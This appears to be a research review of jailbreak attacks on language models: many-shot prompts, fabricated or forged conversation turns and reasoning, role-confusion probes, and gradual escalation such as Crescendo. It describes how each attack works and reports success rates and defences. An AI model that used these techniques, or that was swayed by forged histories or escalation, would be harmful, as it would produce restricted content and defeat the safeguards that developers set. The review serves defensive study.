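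The researchers next trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply. In tests with up to 30 examples, the fine-tuned model's intercept had risen again, but the exponent was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave a similar result. Both methods made the models safer at the start, but the models still learned to comply from the examples in the prompt.

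Changes to the prompt varied widely in how well they worked. With 205 planted examples about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting refusal examples at the start lowered this only to 54%, while written warnings before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured whether such warnings made the model worse in ordinary use. Anthropic's post announcing the findings, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reported that the company had briefed other developers in advance and added mitigations to its own systems.

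### Flattening the curve

A year later, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) obtained the flatter slope that the earlier training had failed to produce. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, normal conversations, and a harmless pattern-learning task. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the operator strips role tags from a user's message so that planted turns look less like real ones. Half of the attacks in the training data imitated what an attacker might write under sanitisation, and they think this variety explains why their training generalised better.

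With 48 planted examples, one of two judge models rated 56% of the original model's answers to one set of harmful requests as appropriate, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's. In the test that tries to elicit insults, the share rose from 4% to 100%. Sanitisation alone was enough on all three sets of harmful questions but not on the insults test, where only 27% of replies were appropriate. The researchers suspect that some of sanitisation's success came about because the small model had difficulty parsing unfamiliar tags, so a more capable model might benefit less.

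The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer innocent requests. This suggests, at least for one small model, that resistance to planted examples need not weaken in-context learning. However, no test exceeded 8,192 tokens. On one set of requests the slope had not disappeared, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work again at roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens.

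Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, kept the model's weights fixed and put one refusal example after the user's request. The defence depended heavily on this placement. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many-shot attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. The effect of placement may also explain why refusal examples at the start did so little for Claude 2.0.

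Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a temporary form of fine-tuning. As they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that each example acts like a small training step on harmful data, and that the refusal example acts like a step in the opposite direction. They measured the drift, but they did not directly test the approximation behind the equivalence with training. Their account of the defence also has a problem, because Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. It can only affect later computation, and a simpler explanation is that the most recent example has the most influence.

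The study also found that, among newer models, many-shot attacks with no defence succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. These rates are far below the consistent success on Claude 2.0, although the requests and judges differ, and none of these models is still at the frontier. The paper attributes Llama's 63.5% to 32 examples in one place and to 64 in another.

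*PANDAS* (2025), a study of five open models released after the original many-shot work, found that attack success did not always rise with the number of examples. It suggests that some developers had trained their models against long attacks, perhaps with particular numbers of examples. A clean power law may therefore describe later models less well than those that predate the attack.

### Long contexts without harmful examples

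Some results from 2025 do not fit the idea of learned compliance. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material before asking 50 clearly harmful questions. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusal in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did. So did a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless text. When the researchers fitted different numbers of examples into the same context length, the length predicted attack success better than the number of examples did. As the context grew, attack success rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

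Harmless exchanges might still work by encouraging affirmative replies, since each one shows an assistant doing as the user asks. Dummy text shows no assistant complying, so the model cannot learn compliance from it. But the context was not the only influence in these experiments, because the prompts also instructed the model to play a malicious role. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length.

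*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used no such role and combined each of 80 harmful requests with long, harmless passages on a related subject. The success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 23% to 29%, a difference of about five requests. Mistral-7B refused less often as the context grew, but its success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because it also became worse at the tasks.

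Unrelated filler had much less effect on Llama in this study, whereas Kim and colleagues found dummy text highly effective. The malicious role in the earlier prompts may explain the difference, but neither study tests this. Harmful examples also have some effect of their own. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a many-shot attack succeeded on 50% of the requests, well above the rate for harmless context.

Shah and colleagues propose that related text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. They also point out that in safety training a refusal usually comes directly after the request, so a request surrounded by thousands of harmless words is unfamiliar input. That would make the effect a case of mismatched generalisation, in which the training doesn't cover long inputs. The models they tested refused more often when the request came at the end of the context, and the researchers recommend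 that developers put the user's goal there.

The effect of length varies by model, however. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to models working as tool-using agents and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell, from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract but only by half according to the main text.

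A higher refusal rate in a long context may not mean greater safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a study of questions built on false premises, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% in a context of about 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 reached 78.8% at 512,000. The questions were misleading, not dangerous, so the refusals had little to do with harm. With 200,000 tokens of filler, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals.

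## Invented conversation turns and how a model judges who is speaking

Many-shot attacks need long prompts because each planted exchange has only a small effect. A fabricated turn can have a much larger effect when it belongs to the same conversation as the forbidden request and shows the assistant already agreeing to help.

### A false record of agreement

Suppose the model trained to refuse film spoilers runs behind an API, where whoever sends a message also supplies the conversation history. An attacker writes a first message asking why a certain film's ending is so admired. The attacker then writes a paragraph about the film's themes that ends with an offer to describe the final scene, labels it as the assistant's reply, and adds a last user message saying "Yes, please."

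This last message doesn't mention a spoiler, so a filter that checks only new messages wouldn't block it. The forbidden request is in the offer, which is attributed to the model in the history. In most text, someone who offers a description and hears "yes" goes on to give it, so the spoiler is now the likely next step. A refusal would contradict the previous turn, and the model has no way to check whether it wrote that turn. This is a case of competing objectives, because training to keep a conversation coherent now favours an answer.

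In 2024, Wei, Chen and colleagues described attacks with fabricated turns, which they called context injection. Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft tested the short form in the example above in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), and named it the Context Compliance Attack. They tried it on 18 models with 11 tasks, from writing ransomware to composing a foul-mouthed rant about inflation. Each model had five attempts at each task, and the researchers counted a task as a success if any attempt produced the restricted content. Only the two Llama-2 models resisted every time. Both Llama 3.1 models complied on all 11 tasks, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 complied on six. Most of the successes came on the first attempt.

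These models are now outdated, and the researchers tested only one request per category. They checked the outputs by hand, which makes the successes more credible, but they did not report how often the same models answered the same requests without the false history. Most models produced restricted content after a simple fabricated exchange, but some might have written the rant anyway, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the fabrication.

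### What the invented answer adds

Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect of the invented turn in *Response Attack* by removing parts of the attack one at a time. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

In this attack, a second model that does not refuse rewrites the harmful request in milder terms and answers it. The request and answer become the false history, and a final message asks the target model to build on them. In one version, the invented answer is complete and the final message asks for something further. In the other, the answer is an outline that the target has to fill in.

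The tests used the HarmBench benchmark and eight models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. With up to three dialogues per request, the average success rate was 94.8% for complete answers and 89.1% for outlines, compared with 6.7% for a many-shot attack. The table shows the results of changing one part of the complete-answer version, with a single dialogue per request.

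| What the target model received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 78.7% |
| Reworded request alone, with no invented answer or follow-up | 48.5% |
| Original request in place of the reworded one | 57.2% |
| One line of agreement in place of the invented answer | 40.5% |
| Invented answer and follow-up, with no earlier user request | 75.6% |
| Everything in one message, with written role labels | 74.6% |
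| Everything in one message, with no labels | 74.8% |

The invented answer and the follow-up together added about 30 percentage points to what the reworded request achieved alone, while a bare statement of agreement added nothing. This suggests that the model responds mainly to the substance of the earlier answer, and that consistency with an earlier promise matters less than the film example implies. However, the follow-up may also make less sense without an answer to build on.

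Miao and colleagues attribute the attack's success directly to the invented responses, which holds on average but not for every model. On GPT-4.1, the reworded request alone succeeded 51.0% of the time, while the original request with an invented response succeeded only 20.0%, so the milder wording mattered more than the invented response.

A success also means less in the version with complete answers, because the attacker already has a full harmful answer from the second model before contacting the target. The success shows that the target stopped refusing, but the attacker may have learned little new. The version with outlines is closer to a case where the attacker needs the target's help, and it succeeded 73.3% of the time with a single dialogue.

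### The same content in three formats

The last two rows of the table concern the role of the chat format. When Miao and colleagues put the whole false conversation into a single user message, success fell by only about four points. In a similar comparison in *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop.

Their method searches automatically for simulated dialogues that elicit harmful replies. A language model writes a dialogue, the target model replies to it, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of the reply from 0 to 5. The highest-scoring dialogues then serve as examples for new ones, with up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests. The target receives each dialogue in a single API call, so all the earlier turns are fabricated.

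To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers sent each target model the final request alone, then the whole dialogue as one user message, and then the dialogue as separate turns. Each cell below gives the share of requests whose reply scored at least 4, followed by the share whose reply scored 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions.

| Target model | Final request alone | Full text in one message | Simulated dialogue |
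|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 12% | 72% / 38% | 90% / 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% / 4% | 62% / 20% | 100% / 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% / 6% | 94% / 22% | 100% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% / 14% | 66% / 36% | 100% / 92% |
| Average | 37.5% / 9% | 73.5% / 29% | 97.5% / 90% |

The second column adds the surrounding text, and the third changes only how the chat template divides that text. At the lower threshold, the added text accounts for 36 points of the rise and the division into turns for 24. At the higher threshold, the text accounts for 20 points and the division for 61. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues take this as proof that the conversational structure has an effect of its own.

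But the comparison favours the dialogue format, because the search had selected dialogues that worked in that format before they were flattened into single messages. A fairer test would run a separate search, with the same number of attempts, for text that works as a single message. Miao and colleagues wrote their dialogues without feedback from the target model, so their four-point drop is probably a less biased estimate, although it comes from different models and a different style of dialogue.

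The first column also needs some caution. It gives gpt-oss-120b a rate of 48% on direct requests, but the paper reports elsewhere that this model refused all of them. The paper does not explain the difference. The search rewords the final message of each dialogue, so the "direct" requests in this comparison may have been milder than the originals.

The researchers then sent the 40 dialogues that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five commercial models. The replies scored at least 4 in 90% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The spread suggests that training can greatly affect how a model responds to a false history. The two Claude models might still be vulnerable to dialogues found by searching against them directly.

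### When user text looks like a role boundary

Users of a chat website can't submit a history, but their messages still end up in the same text as the role tags. If a message contains the characters the template uses as markers, and the website's software passes them on unchanged, the model's input will contain a role boundary that the software didn't add. The model may then read the rest of the message as an assistant turn or even a system message.

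In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used fabricated dialogues to exploit this weakness, and they credit SQL injection as the inspiration. In both attacks, some of the characters a user enters act as control symbols. Another attack on chat templates is called SQL Injection Jailbreak for the same reason, though it targets only the language model and involves no database or SQL query.

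Software can prevent users from inserting genuine turn markers. Most models reserve special tokens for these markers. A careful application produces the tokens only when the template inserts a marker, and it breaks the same characters in a user's message into ordinary tokens. Unlike parameterised queries for databases, this is only a partial solution, because a language model may still respond to text that merely resembles a turn.

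Meng and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on ten models from 2023 and 2024. With a single attempt per request on AdvBench, the first version succeeded 90.6% of the time on Gemma-2-9B but never on Llama-3.1-8B. The second succeeded 28.7% of the time on Gemma and 65.4% on Llama. On GPT-4o, the first succeeded 13.3% of the time and the second 52.8%. These rates depend considerably on the judge, and under a second safety classifier the second version's rate on GPT-4o was 73.9%.

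These rates don't measure how often a chat website would mistake user text for a role boundary, because the researchers ran their tests through APIs, where anyone can set the history directly. The attack's success also depended on several elements besides the false turn, such as a replacement system message. Without that message, the first version's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 57.1% to 1.0%. Without the forged assistant answer and the criticism of it that followed, the rate fell to 14.4%.

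### Forged reasoning

In *Response Attack*, the flattened dialogue without role labels worked almost as well as the original, even though no real or imitated marker identified part of the user's message as an assistant's answer. In their ICML paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation they call role confusion, which is a model's tendency to judge who wrote a text by how it sounds.

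Their first test used a model's reasoning, the working notes that many recent models write before they answer. A model has good reason to rely on these notes because they are meant to guide its reply. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning in the target model's usual style, then placed it in the user's message with the harmful request. The fake reasoning concluded that the request was permissible. In the spoiler example, the user would ask for the film's ending and add a few terse notes concluding that spoilers are allowed after ten in the evening.

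The main tests covered six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, and 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of requests sent directly or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, they complied with about 60% on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini. Three models from other developers complied with 74% to 92% of the requests.

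The content of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the models had assessed the passage as a user's claim, the absurd reasons should have succeeded much less often.

The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the forged passages. When the researchers had a model rephrase each passage in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing a single feature had less effect. Turning the clipped, note-like sentences into standard ones reduced the rate to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. The paper gives 61% as the starting rate both for all the models and for gpt-oss-20b, although elsewhere it puts gpt-oss-20b above 80%. The rate fell in every model, however, so the conclusion does not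 depend on which figure is right.

### How role probes work

The change in behaviour could mean that the models mistook the forged passage for their own reasoning, or that they identified it as the user's text and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues built role probes to separate these possibilities. The probes are small classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations.

Training such a classifier on ordinary conversations would not work, because real user messages both carry user tags and sound like user messages, and the classifier could learn either signal. The researchers took about 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. A passage's wording therefore gave no clue to its role. They also added filler text so that position gave no clue, and they excluded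 the tags' own tokens. This left the classifier with only the tags' effect on the activations for the text inside them.

A probe gives each role r a score by multiplying the numbers in the activation h by a set of learned weights w_r and adding a constant b_r. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s·h + b_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles s. With only two roles, with scores of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. A linear probe like this one can detect a role only if the model represents it roughly as a direction in its activations. Here, "reasoning score" means the probability of the reasoning role, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and "user score" means the probability of the user role, which they call "Userness".

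### Style against tags

The researchers first applied the probes to a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the real reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's and assistant's text scored 5% or less. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so this was a reasonable check that they worked.

Next, the researchers removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have had nothing to detect, but the reasoning passages still scored 83% for reasoning. Finally, they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags. The reasoning passages still scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text.

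The same pattern appeared in 200 conversations across four models. The researchers compared the scores of messages people had written to chatbots under the correct user tags and under tool tags, which normally mark data such as web pages.

| Model | User score under user tags | User score under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
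| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tags lowered the user scores by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags decided the role, the third column would be near zero and the fourth near 100%. Text in the style of an assistant was even less sensitive to the tags, and kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. This result is the most relevant to invented answers because it suggests that a passage written like an assistant's reply can register as one wherever it appears. That would explain why Response Attack lost so little when its dialogue became a single message, though Ye and colleagues did not test that attack.

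Cues other than style can also substitute for a tag. Stating that a passage came from the user raised its user score, as did adding markers from other companies' chat templates. For system messages, position mattered most. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

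### Whether role confusion causes the failures

If role confusion explains the attack, a forged passage should succeed more often when the model represents it more strongly as reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this on 626 attempts, using each of the 313 requests twice, once with the forged reasoning in its original style and once with it in ordinary prose. They grouped the attempts by the reasoning score of the forged text. The success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. The average reasoning score was 79% for forged passages in the original style, 68% for the model's own reasoning, and 29% for forged passages in ordinary prose.

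This is strong evidence that the score carries useful information, especially since the researchers could measure it before the model wrote anything. It is weaker evidence that confusion about roles causes the attack to work. The groups mix two writing styles, and style could affect the score and the success rate separately. For example, ordinary prose might make it easier for the model to recognise the passage as an attempt at persuasion.

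A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages that a gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise, and varied only the text around it. This is prompt injection, since the command comes from a third party. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers statistically controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text. Differences in the command's wording cannot explain the result, but the surrounding text could still have had other effects. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, change the role signal inside the model and see whether compliance changed.

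The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the curve from 9% to 90% appears to come from gpt-oss-20b alone. The forged reasoning also worked on closed models such as GPT-5, but outside researchers can't examine those models' activations, so role confusion is only inferred for them. Using the probes also assumes that roles correspond to directions in a model's activations. A model might represent the real tags separately, in a way the probes miss, and still follow the wrong signal.

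Other evidence shows that tags have some influence. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, moving a phrase across a turn boundary changed whether a model refused. The dialogues in *ContextualJailbreak* lost much of their effect without separate turns, though selection may have inflated the difference. The evidence therefore fits the claim that style usually outweighs tags better than it fits Ye and colleagues' stronger claim that, to a model, sounding like a role is "indistinguishable from being one".

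Even the weaker claim matters for defence, because developers train models to rank instructions by their source (instruction hierarchy training), and this depends on the model's ability to identify the source. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly resist such attacks by recognising familiar patterns. A model that learned to distrust any text resembling forged reasoning would also have to distrust its own reasoning, since the two look alike.

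### Protecting the history

Fabricated turns in the history are easier to prevent than imitation, because the provider of a hosted model knows what the model wrote. Russinovich and Salem propose that providers keep the conversation on their own servers, so that the user sends only the new message and the server adds the real history. They note that storing every user's conversations could be expensive.

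Their alternative is a cryptographic signature. When the model replies, the server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the reply, then sends the reply and the code to the user's application. The application returns both with the next message, and the server checks that they match. Without the key, an attacker who alters or invents a reply can't produce the right code. The code should also cover the earlier turns. Otherwise, an attacker could move a genuine reply into another conversation where it means something different.

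Providers can also stop users from writing the start of the model's reply, which removes a direct way to exploit shallow alignment. This works best with a protected conversation history, since Meng and colleagues partly reproduced the effect by putting the opening words in an invented earlier turn.

All three measures also restrict legitimate uses. Developers edit histories to shorten long conversations, add worked examples or carry a conversation over from another model. They also write the start of a reply to get a particular format. This may be why providers offer server-held history mainly as a convenience. OpenAI's stored history, for instance, is optional, and an application can still send the earlier messages itself, including those labelled as the assistant's. Stored history protects against fabricated turns only if the provider refuses histories sent by the application.

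None of this can protect a model that people download. Whoever runs the model also runs the software that builds its input, so they can easily remove a signature check. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model itself, so that it would reject any history without a valid signature, but they do not describe how a neural network would do this. A user with access to the weights could also retrain the model to ignore the check.

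A protected history also cannot stop imitation inside a single message. A signature shows who sent a message, and here the user did send it. The forged reasoning and the flattened version of Response Attack, which succeeded about 75% of the time, both arrived in ordinary user messages. The same checks would accept a conversation whose turns were all genuine, even if the user was steering it towards a forbidden request from the start.

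## Gradual escalation over a real conversation

An attacker who uses escalation holds a real conversation with the model and gradually moves it towards something the model would have refused at the start. The model writes all the answers itself, so the attacker doesn't need to invent any earlier turns.

A user talking to the model trained to refuse film spoilers might ask how thrillers build suspense, and then how one particular film does it. The model mentions a sealed letter. The user asks why the letter matters to the plot, and then how the director stages the scene where someone opens it. Each question would be acceptable in a film class, and the last one doesn't mention an ending, so the direction is clear only from the conversation as a whole. By the last question, the model's own earlier answers already discuss the plot in detail, and it is likely to continue with another detailed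 answer.

Attackers often remove refusals from the conversation as they go. Automated versions of the attack may delete a question that the model refuses and try another, and some chat products let users do the same by editing a message. The model did write the remaining answers, but the missing refusals matter when researchers compare escalation with other methods.

### Crescendo and foot-in-the-door attacks

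*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an influential attack of this kind. The user opens with a general question on a related subject, then repeatedly asks the model to build on its last answer. The sensitive content therefore comes from the model's replies, and the user can refer to it with words such as "it" or "that". The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven chat systems and models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with ten tasks and at most four attempts at each. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, although a separate output filter caught two of the replies.

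They then automated the attack by having GPT-4 write the questions. On 50 requests from AdvBench, its success rate averaged 56.2% across runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. The best of the four other attacks reached 40.0% and 42.4%. The abstract says Crescendo performed 29% to 61% better than the other attacks on GPT-4, but those figures are the gap divided by Crescendo's own rate. The gap was 16 to 34 percentage points.

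A related attack takes its name from the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology. In a 1966 study, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were later much more willing to put up a large one. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. A second model writes a series of requests that lead from a harmless one to the target request. If the target model refuses, the attack removes the refused request from the conversation history and looks for a smaller step.

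This attack succeeded on average 94% of the time on one benchmark and 91% on another across seven models, including GPT-4o. It had three attempts at each request and used about 16 queries on average. ActorAttack, the strongest earlier multi-turn attack in the comparison, reached 59% and 55%. The other attacks ran with their default settings, so the methods may not have had the same number of queries.

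The psychological name describes the procedure but doesn't establish why it works. A model's earlier answers also serve as examples in its context, and planted examples can change its behaviour even though the model never agreed to anything.

### Accumulation, ordering or extra attempts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why these conversations succeed. Related text may accumulate until an answer becomes the likely continuation. The order of the requests may be essential, because each goes only slightly further than the one before. Or a long conversation may just give the attacker many chances, one of which works.

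These explanations make different predictions. If accumulation is enough, an attacker could shuffle the questions, or replace the bolder ones with mild ones on the same subject, and succeed just as often. If the order matters, shuffling should lower the success rate. If the number of attempts matters most, ten separate conversations with one request each should work about as well as one conversation with ten turns.

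In a small test, Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They first asked about the history of swearing, then about the history of that word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually opened a refusal. Estimated compliance was 99.9% after both earlier turns but 17.3% when the first was left out.

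When the final request named the word instead of saying "it", compliance fell below 1%. The conversation before it was the same, so accumulated context cannot explain the drop, and the wording of the last request must also have mattered a great deal. In another test, the researchers restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time, and compliance generally rose as more of it became visible. Compliance still approached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, which suggests a cumulative effect. These results come from one conversation with one outdated model, and compliance was judged by the first word of the model's reply.

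### Persistence against escalation

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of ordering and accumulation in *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks based on a literature search up to August 2026. They compared three ways of making the same 100 harmful requests. In the direct condition, the attacker asked once. In the persistence condition, the attacker reworded the request after each refusal, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the attacker used the foot-in-the-door attack for up to ten turns. GPT-4o judged the replies, and an attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

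| Target model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct request, while escalation added 39 to 62. The researchers argue that persistence produces a conversation of similar length without any build-up, and conclude from the difference that a conversation's organisation contributes something beyond its length.

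However, the two conversations differ in more than their build-up. The foot-in-the-door attack deletes the model's refusals, while the persistence condition apparently keeps them, so by the tenth attempt the context may contain nine refusals of the same request. If earlier refusals make another refusal more likely, persistence is at a disadvantage unrelated to the order of the requests.

Two sets of experiments give good reason to expect this handicap. In the In-Context Defense experiments, even one or two planted refusals weakened some attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found the same effect in longer conversations. Their attack framework, STAR, gives the model a role to play and steers it over several turns. They kept the final request fixed and inserted a refusal at different points in the history. Compliance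 fell every time, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene.

The persistence experiment therefore shows that escalation works far better than repeatedly asking a model that has already refused. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from escalation itself. Measuring that would require one condition with the same number of rewordings but no refusals in the history, and another with a harmless conversation of the same length before the request.

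### Whether the order matters

The review's second experiment held the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that preceded the forbidden request. These came from a collection in which each question is labelled by severity. In one condition the questions became more severe from turn to turn, in another they were all mild, and in a third the severity levels came in random order. The table gives success rates on 50 target requests, so each request is worth two percentage points.

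| Target model | Rising severity | Repeated mild questions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising severity tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral, although Li, Wulianghai and colleagues write that it gave the strongest results on all the models. On Qwen2, the best and worst conditions differed by three requests. The evidence that order matters is clearest on Llama-3, where rising severity beat both alternatives by at least 34 points. On Gemma, it clearly beat mild questions but finished only three requests ahead of random order.

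The Vicuna results are harder to explain by ordering alone. Mild questions worked as well as questions of increasing severity, so these models didn't need escalation. Yet random order was far less effective. Perhaps a severe question near the start drew a refusal that stayed in the context, as in the persistence condition. The review doesn't report how often this happened.

Asking questions in rising order of severity also always puts the most severe preliminary question just before the target. The advantage of this order on Llama-3 could therefore come from the gradual escalation or only from the question placed last. Shuffling only the earlier questions could distinguish these explanations. The researchers also varied how quickly the severity rose, and found that a steady rise worked best on average but no single pace was best for every model.

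The STAR experiments provide some independent evidence that order matters. Shuffling the scenes of a conversation, without removing any, substantially reduced compliance with the same final request. Shortening the history also reduced compliance, as expected if context has a cumulative effect. But keeping the last two scenes worked less well than keeping only the last one, so additional context doesn't always help the attacker.

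These conversation histories were only partly real, because when the target model refused, STAR replaced the refusal in the stored history with harmless text that the model had not written. The attack therefore falls between escalation and the fabricated turns described in the previous section.

### How much comes from extra attempts

A more successful attack may simply have had a larger search budget, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out. If each attempt has the same chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

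1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the improvement to feedback from earlier replies. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). That figure is a ceiling for plain repetition, because real requests vary in difficulty and repeating one that the model always refuses gains nothing. Even so, the jump from 35% to 86% is not by itself evidence that the conversation did more than provide extra chances.

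The same calculation applies to the persistence experiment. GPT-4o answered 12% of the direct requests, so ten independent attempts could raise success to at most 72%, nearly the same as the 71% for escalation. For Llama-3.3-70B, the maximum is 40%, compared with 44% for escalation. Ten fresh conversations might do much worse than these maximums. The review does not include this test, and the persistence condition is not a substitute because all its attempts share one conversation.

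The original Crescendo study also shows how much repeating an attack can increase the chance of success. The researchers ran each of the attacks below ten times on every request.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one of ten runs | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
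| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |

A many-shot attack needs only one message, while a single Crescendo run can contain ten rounds of questions. On both models, ten many-shot attempts succeeded on more requests than an average Crescendo run did, though the difference on Gemini Pro was small (88% to 82.6%). Crescendo's large advantage per run therefore comes partly from sending more messages.

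STAR comes closer to testing repetition directly. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the dialogue history, the attack became a series of separate requests, and its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell by 25.5 points. Elsewhere the paper reports a 94% success rate for the full attack on this model and benchmark, which would leave roughly 70% without the history. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on the conversation. The separate requests still used STAR's role and softened wording, so repeating the original request unchanged would probably have succeeded less often.

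Other results suggest that resampling alone does not explain why multi-turn attacks work. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed only one attempt per request and still found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, with success tending to increase with more turns. The single prompts came from a different generator, so differences in prompt quality could explain some of the gap. More turns can also give an attacker more chances within a conversation, but a final request that works only after earlier turns is more than a repeated attempt, because those turns change the distribution from which the response is sampled.

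In their systematisation, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared versions of an attack while holding the number of turns and retries constant. One version followed a single fixed plan, while the most adaptive used a language model to choose among plans after reading the conversation so far. Success rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The adaptive version had both more plans and a better way of choosing among them. With another attack, the researchers found that trying more lines of conversation increased success, with diminishing returns. They attribute the increase mainly to a better chance of finding a line that works.

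Extra attempts therefore explain some of the reported advantage of multi-turn attacks, and could explain most of it when the compared attacks have unequal budgets. They don't readily explain why shuffling the same material changes the result, or why attackers who adapt to the model's replies do better with the same number of turns.

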